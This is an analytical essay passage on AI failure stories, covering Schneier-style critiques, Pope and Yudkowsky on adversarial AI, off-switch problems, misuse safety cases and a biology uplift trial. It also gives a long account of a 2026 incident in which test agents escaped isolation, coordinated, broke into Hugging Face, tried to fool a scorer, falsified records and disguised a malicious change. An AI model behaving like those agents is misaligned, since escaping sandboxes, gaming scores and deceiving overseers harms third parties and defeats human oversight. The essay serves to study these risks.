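People who defend the second step, that overseers can't list the paths, often compare the situation to chess. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers therefore couldn't know its moves in advance, but they knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as a chess program gets stronger, people become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move.

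A beginner who can't say how a grandmaster will beat him should still expect to lose, which is a good answer to critics who refuse to worry until somebody explains exactly how an AI would defeat people. But the beginner has evidence for his prediction, because he knows what the grandmaster is trying to do and can look up the results of earlier games. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates the same requirement with a friend driving to the airport. A passenger can predict the destination without predicting the turns, provided he has reason to think that his friend wants to go there and knows the city. People dispute both the aims and the abilities of an AI that doesn't exist yet.

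Chess also starts with equal forces. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested what happens without that equality. The author is an amateur, and the usual rating formula gives an amateur of that strength about one chance in 1.3 million of beating the chess program Stockfish. The result changed when Stockfish started without some of its pieces:

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
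|---|---|
| A knight | Lost each of a few games |
| A rook | Won about 2 percent, with the first win after roughly 50 games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| The queen | Won 9 out of 10 |

titotal won by avoiding serious mistakes and trading pieces at every opportunity, until Stockfish had too few left to set traps. A misaligned AI that people caught early might be in a worse position than a player without a queen, because it would still need people to supply its electricity and computers. titotal doesn't claim to know how large an advantage people would need, and accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent side in a real conflict.

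A reader of the LessWrong copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* pointed out that the result depends on the program. The reader said that engines like Stockfish choose moves as if their opponents will play perfectly, so without a queen they give up most of their attacking chances. Another program, LeelaQueenOdds, was trained to play without its queen against a model of strong human players, who make mistakes. Its rating on the chess website Lichess is between about 2,000 and 2,900, depending on the speed of the game, while titotal's was 1,600 at best. LeelaQueenOdds would probably have won most of those games.

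So the advantage people need depends partly on how well their opponent understands human mistakes. An AI that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing might understand them very well. But it could hardly practise taking over the world without somebody noticing, whereas LeelaQueenOdds could practise the whole game.

Another reader objected that people would have the advantage of an extra queen only if they noticed the danger early, and that a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. The objection is serious if the first system that tries to deceive its overseers is already good at it. If AI systems improve gradually, the first ones to try will probably be clumsy, and people will catch some of them.

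Yudkowsky himself pointed out another limit in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). He wrote that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. The second step is therefore more convincing for a system that has internet access and a company's passwords than for one that can only print chess moves.

Yudkowsky doubts that cutting off an advanced system's access would be enough. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* suggests that a computer with no network connection might send mobile phone signals by using its memory in a clever pattern, or talk an operator into letting it out. It adds that neither would be a real surprise, because people have already considered any strategy they can write down. This form of the second step is the hardest to answer because no list of paths could ever be complete enough, but for the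 same reason, no evidence about particular paths could show that it was wrong.

However, overseers don't always need a list. They may be able to limit every path at once if all of them need the same thing, as every suicide hijacking needed a pilot. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that the physics of energy is so well understood that any power source a superintelligence built would probably be one people had at least considered. An overseer could therefore hope to put a limit on how much electricity a system could obtain unnoticed. Nobody has comparable limits for persuasion or for undiscovered flaws in software, so the second step is much stronger there.

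### Defenders with AI of their own

Lee expects people to have AI on their side in any such contest, and so do Barak and Edelman in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Barak and Edelman distinguish between AI with short-term goals, such as writing a program that someone can check, and AI that pursues its own strategy over years. They think people with the help of short-term AI could hold their own against a long-term AI.

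Their main reason is that the world is chaotic, meaning that small differences grow until prediction becomes impossible. AI Impacts, a research group, illustrates this with a pinball machine. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an initial error the size of an atom is as large as the disks the ball bounces off. Measuring the ball's position a thousand times as precisely lets a player predict only about four more bounces. If business and politics work in a similar way, a much more intelligent strategist can't predict much further ahead than a human one.

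Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, while those who became doctors averaged 7.4, although the company heads earned about three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that intelligence matters less for long-term leadership than for work like medicine. AI Impacts replies that the figures could also be explained by leaders needing another skill, such as charisma, that trades off against intelligence. The scores also come from the ordinary range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

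AI Impacts accepts that chaos makes an intelligence advantage smaller than one might expect, but says this doesn't show that the advantage is close to zero. Many things that people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable. Pinball also suggests another weakness in the argument. Good players watch the ball and use the flippers instead of trying to predict 12 bounces, and someone with faster reactions keeps the ball in play for longer. Similarly, an AI that could respond to events more quickly than people might do well without a long-term plan.

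The argument about tools also depends on whether people can trust them. In Arbital's article on the AI safety mindset, Yudkowsky warns that very capable systems might cooperate, which would ruin a plan to have them keep each other in check. Barak and Edelman would reply that a tool with only short-term goals has no reason to join in. But they were writing when GPT-3 was still a leading language model. Companies have since given AI agents much longer tasks, so the line between such tools and AI with long-term goals is now less clear.

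Barak and Edelman's practical advice holds up better against these objections than their forecast does. They want more research on preventing harm, such as using AI to write provably secure software. That would hinder both a misaligned AI and human criminals. This defence doesn't depend on predicting a particular scenario, and it would be worth having even if misaligned AI never became a serious threat.

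### Whether there is an adversary at all

The first step assumes that the system is already misaligned. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, challenged this assumption in 2023 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He argued that people who train AI systems to have good values usually face no intelligent adversary looking for flaws in their methods. He still put the chance of doom at about 5 percent.

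Pope argued that a security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. He said a training technique that gives an AI values compatible with ours 99 percent of the time will keep doing so, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, doesn't adapt to defeat it. He therefore thinks such a technique would be very close to a full solution.

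He accepts that some people do attack AI systems, for example by trying to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but in his view the chatbot isn't trying to trick itself. He also thinks it is a mistake to demand a system that nobody could ever corrupt. Extreme pain or hunger could make any decent person behave badly, and we judge people partly by whether they try to stay out of such situations. An AI that wanted to keep its values could also try to avoid situations that would corrupt them.

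Pope is right about the difference between training and an attacker. But whether a technique that works 99 percent of the time nearly solves the problem depends on how often developers use it and what happens when it fails. If they train 100 systems separately, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. That may be acceptable if people can find any that fail and switch them off, but it is far too high if a single failure could kill everyone.

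Critics replied that the danger comes from the system that training produces, which could work out how to defeat its developers if it were intelligent enough, even if the training process can't. A technique might work well on systems that can't reason about it and then fail on one that can. Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that a security mindset would then be appropriate, but he answers that a system nobody has built can't interfere with the research meant to prevent it.

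Training is also a search, even though it isn't an opponent. It looks for a model that gets a good score, and if the developers choose the wrong score they may get a model that is good at the wrong thing. Their tests can have a similar effect. Suppose half of all training runs produce a system with bad aims, and the tests catch 98 percent of those systems. A developer throws away every system that fails and trains another until one passes. The chance that the survivor has bad aims is

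(0.5 × 0.02) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 2%.

This is much better than 50 percent, so the tests are worth running. But if the survivor does have bad aims, then even if nobody plotted anything, it is of a kind that these tests miss, and running them again may not help.

The disagreement comes down to how often training leads to a misaligned system that searches for ways round its overseers. Yudkowsky's side thinks that good values are a small target and most choices of score and data will miss it. Pope thinks the target is easier to hit because developers have so many examples of people following human values, and models tend to learn behaviour that their data demonstrates often. The chess comparison can't settle this. If m is the chance that training produces such a system, then

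P(failure by this route) = m × P(the system finds a path that works).

If m is 1 percent, the whole risk is about 1 percent, even if the second probability is 99.996 percent. An argument that a superhuman opponent would win bears only on the second probability.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book supports its conclusion with vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since they were answering claims that their own work will destroy the world. But the complaint matters if it is correct, because parables about clever opponents offer little evidence.

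### A design that doesn't search for a way out

Yudkowsky, like Pope, wants to avoid creating hostile AI systems rather than try to outwit them. Pope acknowledges that they share this aim and that Yudkowsky thinks it is much harder to achieve. Arbital calls the aim the non-adversarial principle, which holds that developers should design an AI so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the AI has an off switch, they should first ask how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch.

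Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* ranks the options. Ideally, developers direct the AI to search for things they would be happy for it to find. Where they can't do that reliably, they stop it from searching at all. As a last resort, they try to make sure that a harmful search finds nothing. Yudkowsky compares this last resort to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts, but its presence is no reason to let the core melt.

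This principle changes the purpose of a failure story. If a story describes an AI that escapes through a badly guarded network, an ordinary paranoid would guard the network better. Yudkowsky would do that too, but he would mainly ask why the AI tried to escape, since the attempt shows the developers were wrong about what they had built.

The principle is hard to apply because a search for something harmless can contain a harmful one. An AI that wants to fetch coffee can't do so after someone switches it off, so if it is intelligent enough it may look for ways to stay on. Arbital describes what could happen when developers try to correct this:

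- If they make the AI want the off switch to exist, it may still want nobody to press it.
- If they make it want people to press the switch whenever they choose to, it may try to influence what they choose.
- If they make it want to shut down after someone presses the switch, it may first build another system to fetch the coffee.

Each repair moves the problem somewhere else, which looks like displacement, although the AI is not hostile to its makers and its only goal is to deliver coffee. Arbital calls applying the non-adversarial principle in practice a major open problem.

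All three examples assume an AI that pursues one goal as far as it can. Pope doubts that training usually produces such systems. He thinks language models predict text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill without wanting to get lower, and he points out that water doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower still. His comparison fits a model that only continues text, but less clearly applies to agents that companies train to complete long tasks, because those agents look for ways past obstacles, which can include an off switch.

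### Three kinds of failure story

"Misaligned AI" covers cases with and without an opponent, and Schneier's critique fits some better than others. Three stories about a hospital show the difference.

In one story, managers tell a system to schedule scans in order of arrival and forget to make an exception for emergencies. The system follows the instruction, and a patient dies. The system doesn't resist when the managers add the exception, so the mistake stays corrected.

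In another, the hospital trains a system to reduce recorded waiting times. The system learns to have patients register late, which lowers the recorded times, so the hospital forbids late registration. After more training, the system splits each long visit into two short ones. It has no plan to deceive anyone, but the hospital's fixes keep failing.

Yudkowsky describes a case of this kind in which nobody had noticed the exploit. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that an AI trying to get better at compressing what it sensed would do science and create art. Arbital's article points out an easier way to score well. The AI could have a device encrypt a long string of zeros, so that the output looked random and impossible to compress, and then reveal the key.

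In the last hospital story, the system knows it is being tested. It schedules patients properly while the managers are watching so that they will give it control of the hospital's budget. This is scheming, and of the three stories, only this one has an intelligent adversary in the full sense.

| Premise of the movie-plot critique | Mistaken objective | Score exploited without a plan | System that schemes |
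|---|---|---|---|
| Detail distorts a story's apparent likelihood | Holds, but records of similar mistakes can correct the estimate | Holds for one particular exploit, less for the claim that some exploit exists | Holds, with the least evidence to correct the estimate |
| The attacker moves when defenders block one scenario | Fails, because there is no attacker and the mistake stays corrected | Holds as long as training continues | Holds, and the system may also hide |
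| Budgets are limited | Holds, but each repair lasts | Holds, and repairs may not last | Holds, and money spent on one plot is most likely to be wasted |
| Visible, specific defences bring rewards | May hold, but does little harm because the specific repair works | Probably holds | Probably holds, and does most harm because the system can learn to pass a visible test |

The entries for the last premise are guesses about how companies and regulators would behave. The second premise matters most. It is false when the AI has a mistaken objective, so Schneier's argument against fixing one scenario at a time mostly doesn't apply. The hospital should add the exception for emergencies, even though a story about a dead patient and a broken scheduling system might sound like a movie plot.

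His case is strongest for the scheming system, where all four premises probably hold. This counts against the claim that an intelligent adversary exempts AI stories from the critique, because the adversary is the reason defences against a single scenario achieve so little for the resources they use. But the critique applies much less to a scheming story that serves as a counterexample to a safety plan. If the managers plan to hand over the budget to any system that behaves well in tests, the story is a problem for the plan even if that exact plot is unlikely.

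It would still be wrong to reject every plan that has an exotic flaw. Yudkowsky approves of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers treat any bug that could crash it as a security hole, because a crash shows that they were wrong about how their program works. That makes sense because people choose OpenBSD for its security, but the maker of a word processor would probably do better to fix the bugs that customers complain about. How much an unlikely flaw matters depends on how much harm a failure would do and what else the developers could do with the money needed to fix it.

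### The differences that remain

Terrorism and computer crime have records, though these are a poor guide to rare disasters. There is no comparable record of AI systems more capable than their overseers. There are no established methods either. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the MIRI dialogue, considers a system so new that its designers have to invent their own best practices. The lack of a base rate doesn't justify a high estimate or a low one, and American insurers seem to have made both mistakes with terrorism.

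An AI developer also builds the possible attacker. It can choose the AI's training data, test the AI repeatedly, change its training if it behaves badly, and limit what it can access. No government could choose what al Qaeda wanted or test the same hijacker a thousand times. For AI, Schneier's advice to act at the beginning of a plot would mean acting during training. But the developer also gives the possible attacker its skills, its computers and often its access to other people's systems, and may be in a hurry to sell it. And a careful developer's work doesn't protect anyone from a careless competitor's system.

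Finally, some errors may be irreversible. After the attack on Mumbai, India still had a government, a police force and the chance to learn from its mistakes. Emergency response, one of Schneier's preferred defences, works only if there are survivors who are able to respond. Suppose developers release ten systems, each with an independent 5 percent chance of failing badly. The chance that at least one fails is about 40 percent. If people can recover from a failure, the developers can use what they learn to make the next release safer, but if the first failure is permanent, that 40 percent is the chance of losing everything.

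Some alignment researchers hope that weaker systems will fail first in ways that people survive, so that developers can see which paths to failure they had missed. This would probably happen with mistaken objectives and with systems exploiting how they are scored, since these problems tend to show up in ordinary use. A scheming system might give less warning, because a patient enough one would behave well until it no longer had to.

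## What capability tests and incidents show about AI failure stories

The warning people get of a dangerous AI system depends partly on what earlier tests and accidents reveal. This evidence is easiest to use when the attacker is a person and the AI is only a tool, because the defender can start from an ordinary attacker profile and ask how much money, skill and time the AI would save.

### Putting a price on misuse

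*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this calculation for an imaginary AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The attacker in this one is a novice with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. His efforts count as an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks on them.

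The developer estimates how long novices will keep trying before they give up, and how their chance of success grows with time. Together these give

expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) is how common it is for a novice to stop after time t, and p(t) is the chance that he has succeeded by then. The developer does the calculation once for a world without the assistant and once for a world where the assistant answers everything. To measure how much the safeguards help, the developer pays a red team to try to get harmful requests past them and records how long this takes. The safeguards would delay a novice by the same amount. If he needed two months with an unprotected assistant and the safeguards added another month, he would need three.

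Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year, and the safeguards waste half of their time. With invented chances of success, the sum looks like this:

| | No assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 novices who stop after two months | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 20 novices who stop after six months | 1% | 3% | 1.1% |
| Expected successes a year | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

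The assistant adds 0.72 successes a year without safeguards and 0.10 with them. These estimates require guessing how long a novice would take to find a trick that gets around the safeguards, but not which trick he would use.

The calculation depends on a guess about the route to harm. The safety case rests on the claim that the assistant could add serious risk in only one way. If that is wrong, novices can switch to a route that nobody measured. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the assistant on especially easy tasks involving that kind of harm. If the red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with harder ones.

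How quickly someone could cause harm also matters, because the imaginary developer allows itself a month to respond to new danger. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after somebody found a trick that defeated every safeguard. A harm that a novice could cause in a few days would leave no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and warn that very cautious estimates could amount to "crying wolf".

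### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can measure one part of that calculation, the link between time and success. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading language models of summer 2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Nobody taught either group the methods or told them which materials to choose.

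The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), and the difference was not significant. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These results fit Schneier's remark about his contest entries that the hard part is execution.

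They are weaker evidence that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs of a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

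When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. If AI multiplied the success rate of a whole attack by the same factor, the 0.28 successes a year in the example above would become 0.40, but anything from 0.21 to 0.73 would fit the data. A company therefore can't tell from the trial whether AI leaves the danger roughly where it was or more than doubles it.

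The trial does give a rough idea of how hard it is to carry out a step that failure stories often treat as easy. Nielsen's cult member asks an AI to design a virus, but after getting an answer, a real attacker would also have to find materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial required. On the other hand, a cult can pick its most skilled members and let them work together for years. The models have also changed, since OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial and was testing GPT-5.6 eleven months later. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

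### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents broke into a company that no person had told them to attack. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each task gives an agent a program and one flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into with the flaw provided, though they had intended all of them to be breakable. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet and each other.

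Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main events, from the August reports by OpenAI and by outside investigators, were these:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. Some reach the internet. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to ExploitGym, but those on call advise that the test need not stop. |
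| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the store. OpenAI discovers that agents had taken control of it, replaces it and blocks the route they used. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests. Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet by another route. |
| 10 July | An agent finds working Hugging Face passwords or keys online and shares them. |
| 11–12 July | Hundreds of agents join an attack on Hugging Face. |
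| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in. |
| 20 July | OpenAI works out that its own agents were probably responsible. |

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. They went from a single server to administrative access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, though the company says this did not affect its customers' data.

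Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

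The 700 agents were no more than 3.5 percent of those in the test, if there were at least 20,000. But most of the others never saw the message board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. An estimate based on a single agent's behavior would have missed this, because one agent's discovery quickly became a ready-made tool for hundreds. An attack can thus become commodified in a few hours, even if nobody sells it.

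Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

### What the agents were after

The first explanation, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents wanted to cheat by finding answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR's investigators later concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for their tasks, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the data the wrong way.

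OpenAI had not set up any such check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they already had. Looking for answers may still have played some part, since OpenAI says agents downloaded private files belonging to a similar test.

Words like "wanted" and "believed" are shorthand here for the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. In that reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected the results to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents. One researcher pointed out to METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

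Some agents behaved as if the group's success mattered more than their own. "Recruiters" looked for agents that had nearly used up their budget and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but give the others useful information.

Some of the agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their work, and about 7 percent falsified small parts of it. Whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. But METR describes one agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, which could have misled Hugging Face's staff.

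The conclusions about the agents' motives are less certain than the number of servers they reached. The records were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They also had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models, chose the dates under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report.

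### How much of a takeover story has happened

An account of these events written in 2024 would have sounded like a film. Hundreds of AI agents discover each other, set up a secret message board, organise themselves under coordinators and break into a company. People can no longer dismiss a failure story merely because it includes such things. It helps to take a typical story of an AI takeover apart and compare each step with the evidence:

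| Step in the story | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| The system knowingly goes beyond its task | Strong |
| It escapes from an isolated environment | Strong |
| Copies of it cooperate against the rules | Strong, and two different models cooperated |
| It deceives the people overseeing it | Limited, since most of the effort went into fooling a scorer |
| It pursues an aim that outlasts the task | Neither METR nor OpenAI reports one |
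| It turns access to computers into power over people | Neither METR nor OpenAI reports an attempt |

Lee argued that even if an AI suggested hacking into someone else's data centre, there would be no reason to let it. The incident is fairly direct evidence against relying on this, because nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them a way to install software packages, and the agents worked out the rest of the attack themselves. People's mistakes, including passwords left on the internet and an alarm that didn't stop the test, made the attack much easier, but a safety plan has to work in companies where people make mistakes.

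Lee's broader point about ambition has held up better. The agents gathered far more access than a test could require, which fits the old argument that power is useful for almost any goal. But they seem to have sought it only to get a better score. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test. When other agents found no connection, it appeared to lose interest, though its record ends soon afterwards. After Hugging Face cancelled the stolen keys, some of the remaining agents noted that the keys no longer worked and decided to wait. A system with a lasting aim of gaining power would have had good reason to look for another way in.

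This resembles the hospital system that keeps finding new ways to improve its recorded waiting times, except that these agents planned, cooperated and sometimes deceived. When OpenAI closed one route in early July, agents found another within two days of the restart. They may have had a head start, because OpenAI says that the research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. Displacement here required only a score and enough persistence. After 20 July OpenAI stopped trying to close single routes. It first denied the test machines all outgoing network access and later removed the software store from that environment.

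In a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Calling it a major warning shot is reasonable. Whether more warnings will come depends on how quickly AI systems learn to hide such behaviour. July's events are weak evidence about that, because these agents did very little to hide from people.

### Stories that came true and stories that didn't

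Writers have produced many AI failure stories, and if enough of them describe different disasters, one will probably match whatever happens. A fair test needs a claim made beforehand that could have turned out wrong. Lee's remark about the data centre qualifies because he published it in 2024 and left little doubt about what he expected. A general prediction that AI systems would misbehave is a weaker test because it was much less likely to turn out wrong.

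The incidents people hear about are also a biased sample, because people rarely write reports about tests in which agents follow their instructions. The agents that started the trouble mostly had impossible tasks and plenty of time, conditions that make a persistent system especially likely to break the rules.

The test conditions were also unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stresses that the models were running with reduced safeguards. Testing how dangerous a model could be requires this. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI also said its automatic review system would have flagged many of the agents' actions.

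That is good news about ordinary use, if OpenAI's measurements are right. But even after a hundredfold drop, the behaviour will still occur if there are enough agents. If one agent in 50 tries to break into something under test conditions, and normal safeguards reduce that to one in 5,000, a company that runs 50,000 agents should still expect ten attempts. If the agents can share what they find, one success may be enough. The fact that a break-in happened during a test is also a poor excuse when the servers belonged to somebody else. Companies have to test their most capable models before they know how those models behave, so testing will remain one of the more dangerous stages.

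### Lessons from ape language

A year before the break-in, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the evidence for scheming was much weaker than people thought (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They compared it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who lived with the apes and loved them collected such stories, and the press repeated them.

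Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim mostly repeated signs until he got what he wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues see four similar faults in research on scheming:

- **It relies on anecdotes.** In a well-known story, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out machines. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.
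- **It often lacks proper comparisons.** In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. That could just mean that models follow instructions.
- **It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming.** Researchers write dramatic scenes in which blackmail is almost the only way for a model to reach its goal, then report that it chose blackmail. A model that wavers between two conflicting instructions about shutting down sounds alarming, but nobody would worry if the instructions were about which dessert to recommend.
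- **It describes results in exaggerated language.** A model that can tell a test transcript from an ordinary conversation doesn't necessarily know that it is being tested itself.

These faults are close to Schneier's first premise. A scene with a fictional company, an affair and a threat of blackmail is memorable, but readers may learn more from it about its writer than about how often a model would blackmail someone.

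Summerfield and colleagues left open the possibility that AI systems can scheme, and they answered several likely objections. They conceded that their comparison with chimpanzees breaks down because AI improves quickly and chimpanzees don't, and that researchers may sometimes need to publish before they have run every check. Another objection is that a single example is enough when the worst case is terrible. They replied with the analogy of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. Nobody can tell from one bad call whether he cheated or made a mistake, so they have to see whether he does it again.

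They also rejected the idea that researchers should accept weaker evidence because the stakes are high. They are right that high stakes don't make a claim more likely to be true, but people often have to act before they know whether it is. Someone who gives scheming a 5 percent chance can pay for precautions without inflating that estimate, as homeowners do when they insure against fire.

The break-in avoids some of these faults. No researcher wrote a scene to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face, and the agents had instructions to use only the flaw provided. The damage to real servers doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a model's words. METR also counted behaviour across about 1,300 records rather than picking out the most dramatic ones.

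This is still only one incident, with no comparison group of agents that had tasks they could complete or had no message board. The evidence about motive comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which Summerfield and colleagues consider suggestive but not a reliable guide to how a model reaches its decisions. It is also unclear what to call the behaviour. Pursuing a score through forbidden means, partly at the request of other agents, is worse than following instructions but falls short of plotting against humanity.

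### What a score leaves out

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). The break-in is strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, because a different task or different safeguards might have changed the agents' behaviour a great deal. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

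Even as a measure of capability, a test shows only what a system did on that occasion. ExploitGym's scores could be too low or too high. If 35 percent of the tasks are impossible, a perfect hacker who follows the rules scores 65 percent. A model that submits data it got by other means could score 100 percent without using any of the flaws it was given. The attack ended before the agents had done all they could, because many of them, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR doesn't know.

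Tests can also understate a system's abilities when the people using it lack skill. In the biology trial, 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, so more practised users might have got better help from the same models. Clymer and colleagues try to correct for this by requiring a red team that is more skilled than the novices it stands in for, and paying it well for every success. This gives a more cautious estimate of what novices could do. A similar correction is harder for a system acting on its own, because developers would need testers who can find the most it can do. In July, OpenAI's staff learned much of what a system could do from an alarm six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

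The misuse safety case has a related weak point. It depends on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it will in use, which rests partly on the claim that language models don't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That claim was a fair reading of the evidence in 2025. The agents of July 2026 don't refute it, because they never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. But hundreds of them spent days looking for one, and a developer who wants to rely on the assumption now has to show that such a search would fail.
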